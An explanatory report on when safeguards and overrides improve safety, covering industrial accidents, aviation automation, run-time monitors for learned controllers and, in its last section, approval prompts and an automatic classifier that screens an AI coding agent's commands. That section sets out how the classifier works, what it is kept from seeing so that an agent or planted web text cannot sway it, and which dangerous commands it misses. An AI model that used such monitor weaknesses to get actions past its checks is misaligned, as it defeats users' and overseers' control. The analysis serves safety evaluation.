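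Regulators add rules for similar reasons. According to Hale and colleagues, investigators often attribute a serious accident to a gap in the existing rules, and the regulator then adds a specific rule to fill it. Regulators are also more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for regulating an old one too heavily. Hale and colleagues note that American businesses had to comply with 165,000 pages of federal regulations in 2011. But those pages cover every subject, not just safety, and a page count doesn't show whether the rules work. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre where one of the authors worked, originally commissioned the paper.

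### Safety work that adds no safety

Researchers call safety activities that take time without making the work safer "safety clutter". Organisations produce it by duplicating checks, applying rules to people who don't face the hazard, and specifying simple tasks in too much detail. It tends to grow because organisations find it easy to add a safety task after an incident but rarely look for tasks to remove.

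*Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) draws on three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and on about 200 hours that a researcher spent following crews through whole shifts on 11 building sites. It identifies 11 types of clutter, most of which are useful activities that organisations carry out badly, for example with paperwork that is excessive or irrelevant to the job. Only a few have little value in any form. This suggests that a company should usually try to fix an activity before abolishing it.

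Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023), in *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, asked healthcare staff in Britain and Australia which safety practices they thought had little value. Staff often named paperwork, duplication and intentional rounding, in which nurses visit patients at set intervals whether or not the patients have called.

These studies show what people find useless, but people may be wrong. A nurse can see how long her rounds take but not which falls they prevented. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that more evidence is needed that clutter causes serious injuries, and warn that careless decluttering could remove real protection. Clutter plausibly takes attention away from serious hazards, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

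Clutter also makes it harder to decide who should be able to override what. If half the rules on a site are pointless, workers are often right to break those rules, and they may stop distinguishing them from the ones that keep them alive. The second part of *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013) treats monitoring and adapting rules as central to managing them. If operators override the same limit every week for the same good reason, the organisation should change the limit, so that an override again means something unusual has happened.

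### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators overrode a safeguard that was working correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut.

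About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. Within a few minutes, the operators had turned one pump off and cut back the flow from another. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that normally contains some steam to keep the pressure steady, and they had been trained not to let it fill up.

The level gauge was probably correct, but it didn't show how much water was left around the fuel. Falling pressure at a constant temperature should have alerted the operators to a leak. They didn't realise their mistake for hours, and about half of the core melted.

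The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The operators overrode that safeguard because they were following another rule, about the pressurizer, so the accident is a weaker case for a hard limit than that finding suggests. The commission also found that operators at an Ohio plant had made much the same mistake in 1977. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to send out clearer instructions, but they never reached Three Mile Island.

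Operators sometimes need to stop these pumps, which can overfill the system if nothing is leaking. Soon after the accident, the NRC told plants of this design when operators could override the safeguard and stop them. In most cases, the cooling water first had to be at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. Checking this at Three Mile Island would have shown the operators that they were wrong to override the safeguard.

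### Aircraft that acted against their pilots

On Qantas flight 72, a safeguard intervened although the aircraft was flying normally. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian investigation, one of the aircraft's three units for measuring air data and motion began to produce bursts of false values. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down in response to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

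The captain pulled back on his sidestick, and at first the aircraft didn't respond. The crew regained control, but the aircraft pitched down a second time, according to an interim report (ATSB, 2009). The pilots landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers had readings from three units and could reject most false values, but a flaw in the program let repeated false values from a single unit through if they came at particular intervals. ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. That record doesn't show that pilots need an easier override, because it would also let them defeat the protection when the aircraft really was about to stall. ATSB had no count of the stalls that the protection had prevented, so the two risks are hard to compare. Airbus kept the protection and redesigned the program, which was probably the right choice.

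The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down at high angles of attack. Boeing added it so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings set it off on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

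Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. To stop it completely, they had to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this didn't work while MCAS was operating.

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash describes how the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less. Neither of them cut power to the stabilizer trim motor. A different crew, who had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, did cut it and landed safely. The aircraft's manuals didn't mention MCAS.

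The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. Its simulator tests had left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause, such as a shaking control column and disagreeing speed displays. The Lion Air captain had to recognise the fault amid all of these. Boeing had assumed that b in the condition above was close to 100%, without testing it realistically.

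The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They apparently restored the power so the motor could help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at takeoff power. Even so, an override that works only below a certain speed is a poor backup for a system that can put an aircraft into a dive.

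Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never to push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. These changes make MCAS less likely to be wrong and reduce the harm when it is. They also let pilots override it by pulling back on the column, which they would do anyway.

### How the verdict on Chernobyl changed

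Accident investigators can change their minds about whether operators were wrong to override a safeguard. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded while operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps. Reason points out that the turbine power was meant as a safety measure, to cover the two or three minutes before the backup diesel generators were ready.

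A few months later, Soviet experts presented their explanation at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, relied on it for a report known as INSAG-1. The report stressed the operators' mistakes. They had disconnected the emergency cooling, blocked several automatic shutdown signals, run the reactor at very low power and withdrawn too many control rods.

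The group revised its account in 1992, in INSAG-7, after new information came out of the Soviet Union. INSAG-7 found that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the accident. The plant's procedures allowed the operators to block one of the shutdown signals, and no rule forbade running the reactor at low power. INSAG-7 still called some of the operators' actions ill judged, and they had withdrawn too many rods. But the control room had no convenient display of this, and the procedures didn't make clear how much the number of withdrawn rods mattered.

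INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the reactor's design. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting them from a fully withdrawn position could briefly increase the reaction at the bottom of the core. Specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know about it. They may have triggered the final surge in power by pressing the emergency shutdown button.

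The operators' last significant act may therefore have been to use a safeguard rather than override one. Readers who relied on INSAG-1 would not have learned this. Reason's chapter, written long after the revision, still calls the operators' behaviour the most tragic example of mistaken rule-breaking, although he also says that the test plan made violations inevitable. Counts of overrides drawn from accident reports can mislead, since INSAG-1 would have contributed several that the same group later withdrew or judged irrelevant.

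### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to override some automated systems. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

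Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The Act's original start dates for these duties were 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 have postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

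The requirement for separate verification is sensible, because nurses rarely check each other's work independently even when they have to double-check it. Awareness of automation bias may help less, because people who have become complacent often don't know it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that overseers override the right decisions. A developer could test this by giving overseers cases with known answers, including some the system gets wrong, and counting how often they override its correct and incorrect decisions.

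## Whether run-time monitors make learned controllers safer

In simulated tests, a learned controller with a run-time monitor usually causes fewer accidents than the same controller without one. How much the monitor helps depends on which mistakes the controller makes, and these change whenever developers retrain it. In one driving simulation, extra training reduced crashes by 42% when the controller drove without the monitor, but slightly increased them when it drove with the monitor.

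A learned controller is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. This makes it hard to check in advance. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that such programs lack a full specification, that large neural networks are too complex to analyse mathematically, and that testers easily find failures in them. A common solution is to have a simpler program monitor the learned one as it runs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) calls simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them highly reliable.

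### Switching, blocking and correcting

The Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a backup controller that engineers trust. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) describes the backup's job as predicting when a safety violation is about to happen and taking over. For example, a robot that drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over when a wall is 2.2 metres away because the next check could be too late.

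A shield leaves the learned controller in charge but blocks any action that breaks a formal rule. It also has to block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. If the rule is that the robot's battery must never run out away from the charger, a shield that checked only the current charge would let the robot drive to the far end of the building with 1% left, too little to get back. The shield has to block the trip while the robot still has enough charge to return.

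A filter corrects the controller's action by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. In its standard form, it chooses the action u that

minimises ‖u − u_L‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

Here u_L is the action the learned controller proposes, and x is the system's current state. The function h, called a control barrier function, is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. ḣ is how fast h changes under the action u, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system never crosses from safe to unsafe.

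For example, let h be a robot's distance from a wall. If the robot moves towards the wall at speed u, then h falls at that speed and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away. At 2 metres, the filter reduces a command of 1.5 metres per second to 1 and leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged.

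Some filters only approximate this. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches near the proposed action for one that a trained network certifies as safe, and switches to a fallback controller if it finds none.

### What the guarantees assume

Each design's mathematical guarantee holds only under certain assumptions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these designs.

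| Design | What it does | What its guarantee needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplex | Hands control to a trusted backup | A handover early enough for the backup to recover, and a backup that works |
| Shield | Blocks actions that break a formal rule | A rule that covers the hazard, and at least one permitted action in every situation |
| Filter | Makes the smallest safe correction | An accurate model of how the system moves, and controls strong enough to make the correction |

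Simplex and shields also need a model of what each action will do. On a wet floor, the robot in the corridor might brake only half as hard and need 4 metres to stop, so a handover at 2.2 metres would be too late.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested what happens when a shield's model goes out of date by varying a simulated vehicle's mass and braking force without updating its shield. The vehicle collided mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. A hypothetical 1,500 kg car with a braking force of 9,000 newtons would take about 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. At 2,000 kg it would take about 44 metres, so a shield that still assumed the original mass would let it get about 11 metres too close.

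Updating the shield eliminated the collisions in every setting the researchers tried. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When they were strong, it restricted the controller less, so the vehicle reached its goal more often.

All three designs also need information about their surroundings. According to Ferreira and colleagues, traditional monitors often rely on the system's perception without checking it. A filter can keep a car 10 metres from every pedestrian the camera software detects and still let it hit one that the software misses.

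### Three measures of a monitor

Three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, separate what a monitor contributes from what it costs. They apply to monitors that check learned perception, such as software that recognises pedestrians. Each one is a difference between two averages over the situations the system may meet:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
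- Residual hazard is the safety it would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost is how well it performs its mission without the monitor minus how well it performs with it.

Suppose a program labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. A monitor flags 70 of the wrong labels and 90 of the correct ones. If an unflagged error scores 0 for safety and everything else scores 1, the average is 0.90 without the monitor, 0.97 with it and 1 with perfect labels. The safety gain is 0.07 and the residual hazard is 0.03. If the mission loses one image for each needless flag, the availability cost is 0.09.

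The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, which is 0.10 here. In this example, the safety gain is 70% of that total, which equals the monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations it detects and resolves. Guerin and colleagues warn that the results hold only for the model and conditions tested, so a monitor that scores well on one program may do badly on another.

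### Three monitors on one drone

Adding monitors can reduce the safety gain even when there is no operator to get tired of false alarms. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) studied this in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, using software that helps a failing drone land in a city. A neural network labels roads, buildings, trees and other things in a camera image, and the software ranks possible landing spots. A monitor then accepts or rejects each spot, starting with the best. If it rejects them all, the drone turns off its motors and parachutes down wherever it is.

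The basic monitor ran the same network again on a high-resolution close-up of the spot. A second check rejected spots where the network's predictions of danger were uncertain. A third estimated that uncertainty by running the network ten times with random parts switched off. The researchers tested these on 70 images, and then on copies with simulated fog, camera faults and other problems. The table shows the monitor's safety gain, which is the reduction in the chosen landing spot's average hazard score on a scale of 0 to 1.

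| Images | Basic monitor | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.144 | 0.132 |
| Changed brightness | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| Fog | 0.099 | 0.067 |
| Motion blur | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Shifted pixels | 0.134 | 0.053 |
| Faulty pixels | 0.087 | 0.056 |

Monitoring produced a gain in every condition, but all three checks together never produced a larger gain than the basic monitor alone. With shifted pixels, the full set rejected 82% of the dangerous spots, up from 70%, but it also rejected 27% of the safe ones, up from 14%. Each time it rejected a safe spot, the drone had to use a lower-ranked one or parachute onto whatever was below. The extra checks also took 42 seconds per image, compared with about 2.

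With only 70 images, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The hazard scores also depend on the researchers' judgement about, for instance, how much worse landing on a tree is than landing on grass. The second check improved on the basic monitor when the brightness changed, so an extra monitor isn't always harmful. Still, a developer who looked only at the share of dangerous spots rejected would have chosen the worst combination in several of these conditions.

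### When a safer controller made the car less safe

A monitor's coverage can fall when the controller improves, because a better controller can leave the monitor with only the hardest cases. Similarly, a larger share of the warnings that careful operators receive are false, because these operators prevent most real hazards themselves.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a driving simulator to test whether a run-time monitor makes a learned controller safer. A neural network learned to drive through a town by trial and error, and the researchers saved it at five stages of training. The monitor was an ordinary program that used a laser sensor to track obstacles and braked if the car got too close. The monitor stayed the same across all five stages, and the controller did not use the laser sensor.

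The researchers tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations of each. First they recorded the controller driving alone until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the same trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. The accident rate of the whole car is then

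accident rate = controller's crash rate × (1 − coverage).

The table gives the results in ordinary traffic.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller's crashes per km | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Whole car's crashes per km | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per km, but the whole car's rate rose from 0.120 to 0.125. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the controller's rate fell from 0.69 to 0.51, while the whole car's rose from 0.173 to 0.204. Anyone who assumed that coverage would stay at the level measured in stage 2 would have underestimated the final accident rate by an average of 39% across the four levels of traffic.

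A fall in the monitor's coverage doesn't by itself make a car more dangerous. Suppose a controller creates 100 hazards per 1,000 km. In 80 of them it fails to slow for a car ahead, and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes. In the other 20 a pedestrian steps out from the side, and the monitor prevents only 20%. That leaves 8 + 16 = 24 crashes. If retraining cuts the car-ahead hazards to 10 and leaves the pedestrian hazards at 20, coverage falls from 76% to 43%, but there are only 17 crashes. The car becomes more dangerous only if retraining also adds hazards that the monitor handles badly. If the car-ahead hazards fell to 10 but the pedestrian hazards rose to 30, there would be 25 crashes, even though the controller created 60% fewer hazards than before.

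The stage 5 controller therefore probably created more of the hazards that the monitor missed. The 4% rise in ordinary traffic could easily be due to chance, because it comes from at most 600 crashes per controller. But the rate rose at all four levels of traffic, by up to 18%. The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance.

Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that this can happen, not as evidence of how often it does. The car was immature and crashed about once every 8 km even at its best. All five versions came from a single training process, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The monitor made every version safer, but the test left out crashes that the monitor might cause, so it could not have shown the monitor making any version less safe. On a real road, a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. A better controller might make such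 crashes more likely if it learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that triggered the brakes.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude from their experiment that developers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change, rather than test the monitor once and then keep improving the controller. This is far more work than testing each separately. Retraining can also damage the controller. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft that became safer and better at its task when researchers trained it on its known failures. They had to keep safe examples in the training data too, because a network trained only on its failures may lose its ability to handle situations it used to manage.

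### Training a controller with its filter

Developers can also use a filter while the controller is still learning, which makes trial and error less dangerous. However, the filter may hide the consequences of bad actions. If it stops a robot at every wall and training doesn't penalize these interventions, a controller that drives straight at walls can score as well as one that stops by itself. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that there is always a risk that a controller trained with monitors that intervene will become dependent on them.

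This matters most if developers remove the filter afterwards. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot's controller remained safe after researchers trained it with a filter in simulation and then ran it without one. They removed the filter because such robots have limited computing power and noisy sensors. The training included rewards for respecting the filter's limits, which probably reduced the risk of dependence. But as Zhou and colleagues note, removing a filter also removes its direct enforcement, so nothing will correct the controller in situations its training didn't cover.

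Keeping the filter seems safer, and it works better if the controller has trained with it. In *FAITH* (2026), a new controller trained through a fixed filter scored at least 99.98% on safety in two simulated tasks. When the researchers added the filter only after training, task performance fell because the controller had not adapted to the filter's corrections. Safety also fell slightly.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a larger effect from removing both a shield and the penalty for triggering it. In simulation, a cart balancing a pole strayed about twice as far by one measure, and a small drone about three times as far.

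A controller that has never trained with a filter may not recover from the filter's corrections. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared two filters on a robot that sorted objects near a person. A barrier filter pushed the robot away from danger, often into positions that its training hadn't covered, and the robot completed the task 43% of the time. With a filter that kept it on its intended path, the robot completed the task 80% of the time. A developer who saw only the first result might well remove the filter, as machinists disable interlocks that stop them from working.

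Another approach, in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, is to train the learned controller on the backup controller's corrections so that it needs fewer of them. *Enhancing the performance of a safe controller via supervised learning* (2017) had earlier reduced interventions in a simulated truck by training on safe trajectories. It kept the filter because nobody could prove that the learned part was safe.

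Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would further reduce its coverage. It plausibly would, because the controller would mainly learn to avoid hazards the monitor already catches. The car had two protections against those hazards, so the monitor would still be a useful backup if later training undid the improvement.

Developers can sometimes repair a learned controller before anyone uses it. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), five simulated cruise controllers collided in 12% to 33% of runs. After the repair, none collided in 1,000 runs each, and all five performed their task better. The researchers also certified the repaired controllers mathematically. This is stronger evidence than a crash-free test, but like a filter's guarantee, it depends on an accurate model of the car.

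### Mistakes that the controller and monitor share

A monitor can't catch an error that it shares with the controller. Zhou and colleagues point out that if one learned model both proposes actions and checks whether they are safe, an error in its predictions can affect both decisions. For example, a model that misclassifies a glass door as an open doorway will propose driving through it and then approve the plan.

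Some monitors are part of the learned program they check, such as those that use a neural network's own confidence to detect errors. Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. When that happens, this kind of monitor misses the errors it is most needed to catch.

The drone's basic monitor used the same network as the landing software, but with a sharper image. On unaltered images, it rejected 82% of the dangerous spots that the software proposed. In fog, this fell to 66% and the software's own choices also got worse, so fog weakened both layers at once. Under motion blur, the monitor rejected 94% of dangerous spots but also about half of the safe ones, which made it almost useless.

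Giving the monitor a different sensor from the controller's helps, as a laser may detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses in the dark. But the driving simulation already did this, and its coverage still fell by 19 percentage points between stages 2 and 5. A monitor that doesn't rely on the controller's sensors can still perform poorly in the situations the controller gets into.

### LabGuard and who counted the violations

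The people who test a monitor can also miss the same hazards it does. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for laboratory robots that uses a language model to turn written safety rules into automatic checks. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that stops the robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other. All the tests took place in simulation.

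The researchers' main result is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% after they trained the language model to translate rules into checks. The robot had a monitor in both cases, so the comparison shows that a better translation prevents more unsafe events, but not how much the monitor helps overall.

In live tests on 14 tasks, the monitor changed less than 0.5% of the robot's steps. The robot succeeded more often with the monitor on every task, by between 0.6 and 13.4 percentage points, but success varied so much between runs that many of these gains could be chance. The tests recorded 0.2 to 0.6 violations per attempt. The monitor logged these violations, so the count leaves out any hazard it failed to recognise, and there is no comparable count for the robot without the monitor.

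A separate pouring test does include an unmonitored robot. Yang and colleagues deliberately provoked unsafe behaviour from a weak controller, and the monitor cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. They call the scoring independent of the safety system, but they explain in their appendix that they replayed each attempt through the same checker they had compiled from the rules. Using one checker makes the two robots comparable, but the scoring misses any hazard the checker doesn't cover.

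The monitor also cut collisions from 1.9 to 0.5 per attempt and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. These results are more convincing because they don't depend on the checker's knowledge of chemistry, but they come from only 30 attempts per version.

Another test shows roughly how large the blind spots are. The researchers wrote 70 dangerous scenarios and 30 safe ones. The best monitors caught 41 of the dangerous scenarios and raised false alarms in 7 of the safe ones. With perfectly translated rules, the system would have caught 54. The other 16 needed kinds of checks it didn't have, such as tracking reactions that give off heat. If the researchers had relied on the system's own record of failures, those 16 would have looked safe.

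### Fewer interventions, more accidents

Developers of a learned controller may get annoyed when its monitor intervenes needlessly. They can reduce these interventions by raising the level of risk at which the monitor acts, but Zhou and colleagues warn that doing this merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. Before the Tempe crash, Uber made a similar trade-off by delaying emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

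Suppose a car meets 100 hazards in a year. Its monitor prevents 90 accidents and brakes needlessly 900 times. After the developers raise the threshold for braking, the monitor prevents 70 accidents and brakes needlessly 200 times. Interventions fall by 73%, from 990 to 270, as they might if the controller had improved, but accidents triple from 10 to 30.

Raising the threshold can still be the right decision. If one needless stop in 25 causes a rear-end crash, needless stops cause 36 crashes at the old setting and 8 at the new one, and total accidents fall from 46 to 38. Developers can't tell from the number of interventions whether a higher threshold reduces total accidents, and it isn't clear how often they check.

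Developers can check this by replaying recorded trips with both the old and the new threshold and counting the accidents and needless stops under each. This requires a record of what the controller tried to do as well as what the car did. Zhou and colleagues recommend logging both, because a filter that constantly corrects a dangerous controller can make it look safe. Like the driving simulation, replays can't easily show what would have happened after an intervention that the original trip didn't include. Developers would still need to test the new threshold on a closed track or in simulation before using it on the road.

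## Whether approval prompts and automatic checks make AI agents safer

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some users approve each command themselves, and others leave the decision to an automatic check, a kind of run-time monitor. The company that sells the agent ran the largest comparison so far, in which the automatic check stopped 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped 14%. But independent researchers found that the same check missed most of the harmful actions in a set of harder cases.

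### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a project. The agent proposes a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, that would delete a folder of old test results. The software shows her the command and waits for her to approve or refuse it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default setting asked for approval of every shell command and every change to a file.

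There are several ways to reduce the interruptions:

| Arrangement | What happens to a proposed command | What its safety depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt for each action | The user approves or refuses it | The user reading and understanding it |
| Standing permission | It runs if it matches a rule the user set earlier | The rule being narrow enough |
| Bypass mode | It runs | The agent not making a serious mistake |
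| Sandbox | It runs in an isolated area with limited access to files and networks | Somebody setting up the isolation correctly |
| Automatic classifier | A second program blocks it or lets it run | The classifier recognising the danger |

A standing permission can be much broader than it looks. A programmer who tires of approving Python scripts may let the agent run them without asking, but a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger, so she has permitted almost anything. A sandbox limits the damage without anyone having to judge the command, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and the isolation breaks when a task needs the network.

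The same post describes the classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode and introduced in March 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review afterwards. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a second language model. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it and may allow it.

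The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Otherwise the agent, or an attacker who had planted text in a web page, might get the classifier to approve something dangerous. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. Auto mode also suspends very broad standing permissions, like the one for Python.

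Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users approve out of habit. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

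Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they do sometimes read what it shows them. They reject only 3% of routine commands. The difference is probably due both to habit and to users having fewer reasons to object to a single command than to a plan, which they may reject because it is slow or misses the point.

The figures on bypassing are stronger evidence that users override safeguards. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% of these rules allow any shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can do practically the same things.

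A user who clicks "don't ask again" may not want the agent to have that much freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that learns a user's preferences from her approvals could therefore treat those she gave when tired or rushed as permanent permission.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. A similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, start in bypass mode, but this may well be a coincidence rather than a sign that bypassing makes little difference. The reports and the usage data come from different groups of users, and people who bypass the prompts may do so for longer or riskier jobs.

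Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study.

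Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention. But some of the increase in interruptions is unavoidable, since a user who no longer gets prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop it. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt before or after the agent does damage.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

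To compare people directly with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

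The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
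| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't calculate what people would add to the classifier, but the table provides the figures to do so. If a command ran only when both the classifier and the tester allowed it, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would be stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone.

People add so little partly because they catch few dangerous commands and partly because they tend to miss the same ones as the classifier. They refused 15% of the dangerous commands it blocked (137 of 937) but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Presumably some dangerous commands look more innocent than others to both people and software, much as parts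 of the anti-missile problem were hard for all of Knight and Leveson's programmers.

Under the break-even condition described earlier, this benefit is easily lost. As a second layer, the testers would fail in 95% of the cases that reached them, so the benefit would disappear if having a person there made everything else about 5% worse, for instance because developers put less work into the classifier. Adding the classifier to the testers helps far more. It would miss only 12% of the dangerous commands they approved, so behaviour would have to get about eight times worse to cancel its benefit.

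Users probably do take more risks with auto mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) says the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once. By Anthropic's count, users at business customers that adopted auto mode finish about 25% more pieces of work. If dangerous commands increased in proportion, they would also rise by about 25%, far less than eightfold. An eightfold increase would take a more drastic change, such as giving unattended agents access to new systems.

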